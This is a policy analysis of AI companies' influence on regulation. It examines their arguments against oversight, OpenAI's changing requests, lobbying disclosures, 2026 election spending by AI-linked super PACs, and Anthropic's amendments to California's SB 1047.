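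The weakest premise is that regulation slows Americans more. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the belief that removing safety oversight will bring security through AI dominance the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that AI's real dangers to national security call for stronger oversight. For example, Anthropic warned in its submission that the theft of one frontier model could undermine the whole system of chip controls, because the thief would get the benefit of chips it could not buy. A rule that made companies guard their models better could therefore help the United States stay ahead, even if it slowed them somewhat.

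Still, the argument has some force against a rule that delays every American release for months. To use it properly, a company would have to estimate how long a particular rule would delay releases and compare that with the length of the American lead. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025), the Anthropic co-founder took a middle position, telling a House committee on China that winning the race was "necessary but not sufficient" and that America also had to get safety right.

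### Different state laws are unworkable

AI developers usually offer the same model nationwide, so they may have to comply with every state's law at once. Several companies therefore argue that Congress should preempt state AI laws. Just Security lists preemption, energy and export controls among the main themes of the Action Plan submissions.

OpenAI wrote that state legislators had introduced "781 and counting" AI bills in early 2025, and that this "patchwork" risked "bogging down innovation". The figure overstates the problem because it includes bills on every AI subject, most of which were never likely to pass. The number of laws also matters less than whether they conflict. If one state requires a safety report and another requires a longer one, a company can write the longer report and send it to both.

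Even if a patchwork of state rules is a serious problem, the remedy is one national rule. In 2025, OpenAI instead proposed that companies work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary" basis, and that those taking part get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. This would have replaced a possible patchwork with no binding rule on that subject. OpenAI's June 2026 plan fits the patchwork argument much better because it combines preemption with compulsory federal evaluations.

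### Only developers understand the technology

The bluntest version of this argument is that lawmakers do not understand AI and should leave it to the companies. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found this version in a few of the news articles they studied, one of which included the claim that companies "are better placed to uncover problems".

In formal documents, companies make the milder claim that the science of testing AI is too young to support detailed rules. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes two examples. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent" and that officials should help the methods mature. In 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei, responding to a proposed California law, called the field's youth "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

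If researchers may abandon a particular test within a year, it is reasonable not to write it into law. The law could instead require companies to use the best available tests, publish the results and report accidents. Outsiders know less than developers partly because companies decide who may examine an unreleased model. Outsiders' ignorance is therefore a better argument for giving governments staff and access, as Anthropic proposed in 2025, than for leaving decisions to developers.

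Dickinson also thinks that legislators and regulators cannot gather enough information to write good rules for a fast-changing technology. He would rely on general law, including lawsuits by people AI has harmed, and let judges adapt it case by case. His reasoning gives grounds to be wary of the liability protection that OpenAI requested for companies in 2025. His approach is less convincing for a catastrophe, because the damages could far exceed what any company could pay.

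### How the requests changed

OpenAI changed what it asked of government more than how it described AI. Altman's 2023 testimony and the company's 2025 and 2026 submissions to government all describe AI as enormously valuable and potentially dangerous.

| | May 2023 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties before release** | Testing by the company and outsiders, with a licence or registration | None; a voluntary partnership with the government | Compulsory government evaluation, once the US centre has the expertise |
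| **Could officials stop a release?** | Yes under a licence, though not necessarily under registration | No | No; evaluators could only recommend changes |
| **Disclosure** | Companies publish their test results | Strong protection for information that companies share with the government | Mandatory incident reports and yearly outside audits |
| **State laws** | Not mentioned | Preempt those on frontier model security for companies that take part | Preempt those on the same risks |

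The 2026 plan brings back compulsory testing but leaves out the licence, and it keeps the preemption that OpenAI had asked for in 2025. A change of mind could explain the difference between the first two dates, but the office collecting comments in 2025 was carrying out an executive order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". OpenAI quoted that order at the top of its submission, and asking for licences would have been a strange reply to it. The submission is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI thought it could get than of how dangerous it thought AI was. OpenAI (2025) told the same office in October 2025 that it was pleased the government's finished plan recognised how critical AI was to national interests.

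Anthropic and Meta changed their positions less. Anthropic welcomed the finished plan's support for safety testing but said it still lacked strict export controls and transparency standards. In 2026 Amodei was still calling for limits on chip sales to China, and Meta was still opposing restrictions on open models. Both positions fit the companies' business models, so their consistency is weak evidence that the companies are sincere.

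### What a count of news stories can show

Birhane and colleagues tried to measure how often arguments and tactics like these appear in the news. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of corporate capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research and hyping technology, and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles.

Only 75 of the 100 articles came from a systematic search, which covered news around four events: the first AI summit in Britain, the negotiations over the EU's AI Act, and the later summits in South Korea and France. The search produced 24,629 results from October 2023 to March 2025. The researchers kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by title, and sampled 75 from the 181 that remained. The other 25 articles came from a private forum where researchers shared news about AI regulation.

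Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw and the passages that supported them. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Each pair then discussed their disagreements and dropped any mechanism that either reader still thought the evidence did not support. This is a legitimate way to reach a shared reading, but the low initial agreement suggests that another team could have reached rather different totals.

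Influence on public debate and knowledge, which the researchers' summary calls "narrative capture", was one of the two most common categories and appeared in 55 articles. The other was breaking or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The most frequent justification in the articles was that "regulation stifles innovation", which appeared in 16% of them, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. Competitiveness appeared in 12% and inconsistent rules in 7%.

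These percentages depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories, though hundreds of organisations were lobbying on AI at the time. Reporters can quote a speech at a summit far more easily than they can find out what happened in a private meeting, so the percentages may overstate how common public arguments are compared with other tactics.

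The study also does not show whether the tactics worked, because it counted only possible attempts at capture. The researchers did not compare bills that companies opposed with similar bills they left alone, or trace any argument into the text of a law. They state that their results do not reveal causal effects on regulation, and a researcher quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* repeats the warning.

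Interviews can reveal more about private channels of influence. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy, of whom 15 named agenda-setting as a route for industry influence and 13 named advocacy. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. They agree with Birhane and colleagues that framing is important, which is useful, but their views are informed opinion and do not measure the effect of industry influence.

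The study's list of mechanisms also omits exaggerating dangers, though it includes playing down harms and "ethics washing" (a show of responsibility without meaningful action). The study therefore offers little evidence on whether companies' warnings are self-serving.

### Safety work as a substitute for law

Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 studied how file-sharing software helped people get around copyright law. A company can design its product to fall outside a law, or it can try to change the law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies' safety techniques can also help change the law, by directing regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

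Their main example is a loop involving safety tests. A company promises to add protections if a model reaches a certain level of capability. It presents its tests as rigorous enough to detect that level, so the promise looks reliable and a law looks less necessary. At the same time, it describes the science of testing as immature, so a law looks premature. Governments and universities then fund more research on testing, which makes the voluntary promises look even more scientific.

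They make a similar case about open-source releases. In 2021, Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of its AI Act because it was "critically important to AI innovation". The final Act exempted open-source systems, except in high-risk and certain other uses. The exemption fits the argument, although many people outside the large companies also wanted to protect open-source developers.

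Yew and Judge's claim is about how the safety measures affect regulation, whatever anyone intended. They do not claim that the measures are ineffective or that the companies are insincere. This makes their claim more plausible but also hard to disprove, since almost any voluntary precaution could make a law look less urgent.

The same tests could also make regulation easier. A law that applies above a certain level of capability needs a way to measure it, and company-funded research may supply one. OpenAI's 2026 plan would make government evaluations compulsory, so work on testing does not always lead to voluntary standards. One way to break the loop would be to ask a company that calls the science immature which results would persuade it to accept a binding rule. Anthropic's 2025 submission partly answers this question by naming evidence of critical national security risks.

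### Are the warnings self-serving?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious when AI companies support regulation in general, because companies can easily do so and then object to every actual rule. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that companies signed testing agreements with the government in 2024, while large parts of the industry fought a California bill that would have required basic documentation and review from the biggest developers. OpenAI's retreat from licensing between 2023 and 2025 looks similar.

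That retreat, however, is some evidence against the popular theory that Altman described the dangers of AI mainly to get a licence that would keep out competitors. If the theory were right, OpenAI should have kept asking for a licence, but it asked for a voluntary scheme once the government seemed likely to agree to one. Perhaps a licence was always its second choice, or perhaps DeepSeek's success showed that an American licence would not stop the competitors that mattered most. Either way, the company seems to have wanted light regulation more than a barrier to entry.

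Much of the industry's lobbying money has also gone to people who deny or play down the dangers. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, an openly partisan piece, describes lobbyists for the investor Marc Andreessen who falsely told officials that researchers had "resolved" the problem of understanding how AI models work. According to the same piece, IBM had around ten full-time AI lobbyists, and both IBM and Meta were opposing regulation. If frightening officials were the obvious way to make money from AI policy, more companies would presumably be doing it.

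People outside the companies also give these warnings. Anthropic's submission supports its forecast about biological weapons and cyberattacks by citing the *International AI Safety Report*, whose lead author is the academic computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Officials can therefore take the risk seriously without relying on Anthropic's honesty. They need to be more careful with its proposed solutions, because a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that burdens it least.

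The best evidence that a company is sincere is its willingness to accept a loss. Anthropic gave a modest example when it reported that its own model was getting better at helping with biological weapons. The report could have alarmed customers and invited regulation, but it also advertised how capable the model was.

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was much more expensive. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 26 March 2026 a judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. But in September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals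 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Anthropic may have gained some goodwill from customers and staff, but a company that cared only about revenue would probably have given way. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue to keep some limits on how people use its models. It is weaker evidence about the company's warnings of catastrophe, because the dispute was not about them.

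## Lobbyists, written submissions and election money

AI companies reach American officials through paid lobbyists, written comments to agencies, private contacts and spending on elections. Public records cover some of these channels much better than others, and the best-documented one is not necessarily the most important.

### What companies disclose about lobbying

Organisations that lobby the US federal government must report every three months how much they spent, which subjects and bills they raised, and which chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. For July to September 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a quarterly record for the company, according to Infobae (2026).

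The companies lobbied on much more than AI safety. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Anthropic's subjects included the AI provisions of a children's online safety bill, export controls in a bill called the AI Overwatch Act, President Trump's order renaming AI, and a bill to make data centre developers pay their electricity costs. OpenAI lobbied on copyright as well as safety. Nvidia's subjects included 6G mobile networks, quantum computing and export controls.

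These lists do not show what a company asked for. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a filing that names a bill may not show whether the company supports or opposes a particular provision, and that the amount spent does not show whether the lobbying worked. For example, Anthropic and Nvidia both listed export controls, but Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China and Nvidia has fought such limits. Filings also give one total for all subjects and do not name the officials contacted, so readers cannot tell whether a company met a committee chair or a junior aide.

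The largest technology companies have spent at this level for years. Microsoft has reported at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly reports over $3 million, according to UA.News. Meta spends more than either. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $7.1 million, compared with $4.1 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and $2.6 million for Microsoft, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the industry.

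Anthropic spent $1.6 million that quarter, up from at least $50,000 in the third quarter of 2023. Axios put Meta's spending in that earlier quarter at $5.1 million. Anthropic's spending grew far faster in percentage terms, but Meta's grew by more dollars. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) notes that Meta also lobbies on content moderation, digital taxes, privacy and online safety. The totals therefore exaggerate how far Meta outspends Anthropic on AI.

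Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026). Alphabet and Meta employed 174 of them.

### Why the published totals disagree

The three companies' figures for July to September 2026 add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, put their combined spending at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods.

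Companies may report their lobbying spending under either the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition or the tax code's. The tax code's definition also includes lobbying state legislatures and appealing to the public about legislation. OpenAI and Anthropic used the Act's definition, while Nvidia used the tax code's. Nvidia reported spending $40,000 more than Anthropic, but because the definitions differ, this is very weak evidence that it spent more on the same activities.

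POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $18.5 million in the first nine months of 2026, whereas the figures reported for each quarter add up to roughly $14.2 million. Different methods make the companies hard to compare, but they cannot explain this gap, so POGO must have counted something else as well. The excess is about 30% in both cases, which suggests a consistent difference in what POGO counted.

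Double counting may explain the difference. Outside lobbying firms report what each client paid them, and a client with in-house lobbyists normally includes the same payments in its own total, so adding the two sets of reports would count that money twice. Whatever the cause, $5.79 million is the safer figure for what the companies themselves reported.

Two larger totals for 2025 also measure different things. The biggest technology and AI companies spent $109 million on all their lobbying, according to Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley pours out lobbying, cash & flattery to win over Trump* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counted almost $130 million that Washington lobbyists received for work related to AI. Clients outside the industry pay for some of this work. In 2023, Coca-Cola, Nike and the major sports leagues listed AI in their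 lobbying filings.

### Does the biggest spender win?

The defeat of the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports, suggests that lobbying spending is a poor guide to influence. Amazon spent over $17 million on lobbying in 2025 and Microsoft at least $8 million, and both supported the bill. Nvidia spent about $6 million and opposed it. But Nvidia had White House support, and it only needed to keep the measure out of a larger bill, which is usually easier than getting one in. This is also only one bill, and the companies spent most of this money lobbying on other subjects.

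Not all AI lobbying opposes regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. But Anthropic outspent OpenAI, and Anthropic (2026) says that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and eventually block dangerous releases. The filings do not show how hard Anthropic's lobbyists push for these powers in private.

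### What the European register adds

Organisations on the European Union's transparency register estimate their lobbying costs once a year, usually as a range, so the register is less useful than American filings for tracking a company's spending from quarter to quarter. But European commissioners and their senior officials also publish their meetings with lobbyists, while American lobbying reports do not show which officials a lobbyist met.

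*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* cites figures from two campaign groups on industry lobbying in 2023. One group counted the registered meetings on AI held by high-level members of the European Commission and found that 77% were with industry. The other, Public Citizen, found that industry organisations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington. The first figure is a share of meetings and the second a share of lobbyists, so they are not directly comparable. Neither shows what anyone said, and a commissioner might have learned more from one meeting with an independent scientist than from several with companies.

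### Who brings evidence to regulators

Written comments are the easiest channel to study because their text is public. When an American agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite comments from the public and consider them before deciding. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering information, as the White House did for its AI Action Plan. Each request for comments has a file of documents called a docket.

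Under Wagner's theory of information capture, well-resourced companies could overwhelm an agency with technical material that only insiders can follow. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in 40 AI dockets from 10 federal agencies. They chose only dockets that led to some government response, such as a report or guidance.

The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then mass-produced letters and files they could not use. This left 2,664 comments. Businesses had written 709 of them, more than any other group. The researchers used a language model to extract the citations and checked its output against more than 100 comments they had marked by hand. The model was fairly accurate but far from perfect, scoring 0.81 to 0.86 out of 1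 on a standard measure that penalises both missed and false citations.

Longer comments naturally contain more citations, so a simple count would favour whoever wrote the most. The researchers used a regression to compare comments of equal length:

log(expected citations) = 1.389 + commenter type + 1.261 × (log length − average log length) + organisation + docket

The "commenter type" term is zero for businesses, so its value for any other group is that group's difference from businesses. The last two terms give each organisation and each docket its own baseline. Without them, a company that commented on ten dockets would count as ten independent companies, and a docket where the agency asked for scientific evidence could distort the comparison.

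For universities the commenter term is 0.876. Since the equation uses logarithms, this means that universities cite e^0.876, or 2.40, times as many sources as businesses at the same length. A business comment of typical length has about four citations, which gives these estimates for the other groups:

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
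| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mainly on websites. This is evidence against the view that companies overwhelm regulators with science, at least in public comments. Tran and colleagues point out that it is also hard to reconcile with the industry's frequent calls for evidence-based policy.

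The study is weaker evidence against information capture than it first appears, because Wagner's concern was the volume and complexity of what agencies receive. The regression compares comments of equal length, so it leaves out the effect of volume. A company could also write forty pages of dense technical detail without citing anything. The study's "businesses" include every kind of company that commented, so the result might not hold for the few that build frontier models.

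Trade associations cited legal sources about 3.3 times as often as businesses did, and government documents about 2.3 times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies send informal comments and their associations argue in the terms that agencies use. If so, the count for businesses is low partly because their associations cite sources for them.

The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work unusually often, but found no reliable difference between types of commenter. Just 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses and trade associations, produced 55% of self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

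The paper's title refers to a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen the range of options before a decision-maker, and "issue advocates", who argue for one. Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because those groups cite many kinds of source. The data don't support this conclusion, because a campaign group can cite many kinds of source in support of a single policy, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments favoured.

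They also could not measure whether the citations influenced anyone, because many of the dockets have not yet produced a regulation. Other research they discuss is mixed. Several studies by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her colleagues found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. But Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies often acknowledge comments to protect a rule from legal challenge.

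Even if citations mattered a great deal, companies would still have the advantage described in the cheap-talk models, because a developer's most valuable information is about its own unreleased models, and there may be no public source to cite for it. The study's count of footnotes also would not show if companies helped sympathetic legislators with their work or supported rules that cost their rivals more.

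### Influence that leaves few records

Interviews are still the best available evidence of private influence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* draws on 17 interviews conducted in January and February 2024, before super PACs for AI existed and before the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing any regulation of general-purpose AI. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

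Agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the interviews, means influencing which problems officials think about and how they describe them. For example, a company might persuade officials that the people who misuse AI need regulating, rather than its developers. It might also supply the tests and standards that become the default. A company that succeeds at this early has less need to lobby against particular clauses later.

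Advocacy, including private meetings, informational events and dinners, came up in thirteen interviews. One interviewee said politicians feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Others described trade associations that lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI and give officials the impression that the whole industry agrees. This may let a company support regulation under its own name while an association it funds opposes it.

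In ten interviews, people mentioned companies influencing academics by funding research or promoting particular researchers, and in nine, people mentioned companies controlling what information they release. These counts show which mechanisms well-informed people noticed, not how much effect each mechanism had. The interviewer also showed people a list of mechanisms before asking which mattered most, and this probably made some answers more likely.

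Most interviewees worried about the industry's influence but did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of them doubted that rules could add much of a barrier when training a model might cost a billion dollars. Since 2024 the companies have become much richer and more active in Washington, so the interviews are better evidence of how companies influence policy than of how much influence they have now.

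### People who move between companies and government

Companies can hire lobbyists who already know the officials and understand how a law came about. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reported that large AI developers had hired former congressional staff who had worked on important AI policies as lobbyists. According to Bloomberg Government, the smaller lobbying firms that have become prominent in AI include one owned by a retired Virginia congressman and another owned by a former Google lawyer who had handled the company's relations with Congress.

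*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that some AI companies hired people with close ties to the Trump administration, sent executives to White House events and donated to the president's favoured projects. A company may get meetings through a well-connected employee that it would not get through its technical arguments.

People move between government and AI companies. Michael Kratsios served in the first Trump administration, became a managing director of the AI company Scale AI, and returned to government in 2025 to run the White House office that produced the AI Action Plan. Rishi Sunak, who as British prime minister hosted the 2023 summit on AI safety, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025.

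Moves between government and industry are easy to document, but their effects are harder to document. A former company employee working in government may favour old colleagues, but may also be harder for companies to mislead, which is useful to a government that lacks technical staff. An official who hopes for a job in the industry could go easy on companies or try to impress them with competence. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to compare the decisions of officials who later joined companies with those of similar officials who did not. Such moves are a reason to check for conflicts of interest, but they are not evidence that a particular decision was corrupt.

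### Who pays for the election campaigns

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections in the second half of 2025. They copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 opposing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and many people credited Fairshake with producing a Congress friendlier to cryptocurrency. A campaign like that can also influence politicians in other states who want to avoid being targeted.

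**Leading the Future** started in August 2025. It has one affiliate for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, can run issue ads without disclosing its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million.

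OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections and that the Brockmans gave personally. The AI search company Perplexity is a government contractor, and such companies may not spend on elections, but it gave $100,000 through a separate legal entity, as Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes. Leading the Future said its network had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million. A large total can frighten politicians before the group has spent any of it.

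**Meta** set up its own committees and concentrated on state elections, where campaigns are cheaper and legislators were writing the AI rules that worried it. It gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a committee for California, according to *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians* reported that two more committees, one for each party, supported candidates in states including Texas and Illinois.

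Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million in July and August 2026, calling the refunds "adjustments" without giving a reason, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026). The $65 million figure therefore overstates Meta's election spending by at least $25 million.

**Anthropic** gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports stronger AI safeguards and has allied super PACs for both parties. Many news reports described these super PACs as Anthropic-funded, but Anthropic says both of its donations were for public education and policy work, and that the group cannot use them to influence any candidate's election.

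According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, the restriction became public only after journalists asked whether the first donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the mistaken reports. This probably helped Public First Action, because politicians and donors believed that a very rich company was ready to pay for the group's campaigns.

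Restricted money can still help with elections indirectly. If Anthropic pays for Public First Action's educational advertising, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. American tax rules reinforce this effect because they bar this kind of nonprofit from making politics its main activity. Lawyers usually take this to mean that politics must make up less than half of its spending. If the group spent $40 million on education and nothing else outside politics, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections.

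Public education can also be hard to distinguish from electioneering. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. The advertisement may not count as political activity under tax rules because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

Anthropic also set up a conventional political action committee, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Employees fund it through voluntary donations, legally limited to $5,000 per person a year, and it may give money directly to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

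### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, when he sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

Groups that wanted stronger AI rules spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Over $13 million came from a super PAC allied with Public First Action, and another $3.3 million came from a group funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor. Bores lost even though, on these figures, his supporters in the AI debate outspent his opponents by more than two to one.

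But Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, also put at least $10 million behind Lasher. With Leading the Future's $8 million, that makes at least $18 million, about the same as the outside spending for Bores. The state's governor and the retiring congressman, both of whom Lasher had worked for, endorsed him. He might well have won if no AI group had taken part.

Betting markets and polls do not show that the attacks hurt Bores overall. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and by four points or less in the last polls, in May. The attacks brought him national attention and money from opponents of Leading the Future, so they may have helped him almost as much as they harmed him.

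The advertising dealt little with whether AI needs regulation. Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, even though Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the group's donors. In Texas, the group's first advertisement for the Republican Chris Gober praised him as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI directly, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). Such advertising can help defeat an opponent or win a candidate's gratitude, but the election result is then weak evidence of what voters think about AI policy.

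Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Deterrence could be the campaign's most important effect, but it is very difficult to observe because nobody records the bills that legislators decide not to introduce.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of the campaign. After pressure from OpenAI's employees, Greg Brockman cancelled a planned donation of another $25 million. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies involved in the race that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

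### The results in November

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for both sides. The results were nearly complete, with two races involving Leading the Future's candidates still undecided.

| Group | Policy it wants | Spending in the 2026 elections | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal rule in place of state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
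| Public First | Stronger safeguards | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Comparing Leading the Future's 85% success rate with Public First's 59% is misleading because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. If its 48 candidates had an average 85% chance of winning before it spent anything, about 41 would be expected to win even if its spending changed no results.

Most of the candidates the group backed in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting that appears in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The most expensive loss was in South Carolina, where American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Trump had carried the state by 18 points. American Mission also spent over $500,000 each on Republican candidates in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost, according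 to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

These losses do not prove that the money was useless, because 2026 was a very good year for Democrats everywhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democratic victories in places the party had not expected to win. A Republican who lost by six points might have lost by eight without the advertising. Public First's wins do not prove that its money helped, either. Its winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state law on AI, but both were Democrats running in a good year for their party.

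Money probably mattered more in the primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot simply choose by party. Both networks seem to have believed this. They spent $50.7 million on primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis of election records, as summarised by HR NEWS. In North Carolina, a Public First super PAC spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her primary. The money plausibly changed that result, though this can't be proven.

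Another explanation for the timing is that AI had become unpopular. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do more harm than good. The Intercept concluded that the industry cut its spending once it saw how the public felt. Support from an AI super PAC may have become a liability for some candidates, which would limit what the industry could gain by spending more.

Electing a candidate also does not guarantee a group the law it wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, has called for "federal guardrails". Public First cannot be sure what its winners will do either, but it had better evidence because several of them had already written or introduced AI legislation.

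A federal law on AI would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so a minority of senators friendly to the industry could block one or demand changes. This helps the industry most in preventing federal regulation. Leading the Future's stated aim, a national law that overrides state rules, needs the same 60 votes, so opponents can block that too.

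The next Congress's votes on preemption should give better evidence of the influence of Leading the Future's money than the election results do. Researchers could compare members who received the money with members who did not but who belong to the same party, represent similar districts and previously held similar views on AI. If the two groups vote alike, the money probably went to politicians who already agreed with the donors. If they vote differently, the money may have influenced some votes, although the donors might also have known something about the candidates that the researchers did not.

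## How companies change the text of laws

To judge whether a company's lobbying changed a bill, it helps to compare the first draft, the company's written request and the final text, and then consider what else could explain the changes. The evidence is most convincing when the company requested a specific change, the bill was then changed to match, and the bill's sponsor credits the company. Endorsing a finished bill is weaker evidence of influence, because the company may simply agree with it.

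### Anthropic's letters on SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have made developers write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes if their model cost more than $100 million to train. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on the plans. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support the bill as written. It objected mainly that the state could sue a company over an inadequate plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted each company to decide what its plan contained, the state to punish lies about the plan, and the company to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

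Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. His next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

| Subject | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's request | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Created | Abolish it | Abolished, but another agency got some of its powers | No such division |
| Legal action before any harm | Allowed if a plan fell short of the bill's standards | Only for a missing or ignored plan, false statements or an imminent catastrophe | Narrower, but the attorney general could still seek court orders on any part of the bill | Penalties for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules |
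| Quality of the safety plan | Not an explicit factor in liability | Make it one after a catastrophe | Added | No liability rule |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Identity checks on cloud providers' customers | Required | Remove them | Kept | None |

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and its own version. It thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs but was not certain. Pluribus News reported that Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments they proposed", though not everything Anthropic had requested. This is strong evidence that Anthropic changed the bill, because its list of requests is dated, the text changed to match several of them, and the sponsor credited the company.

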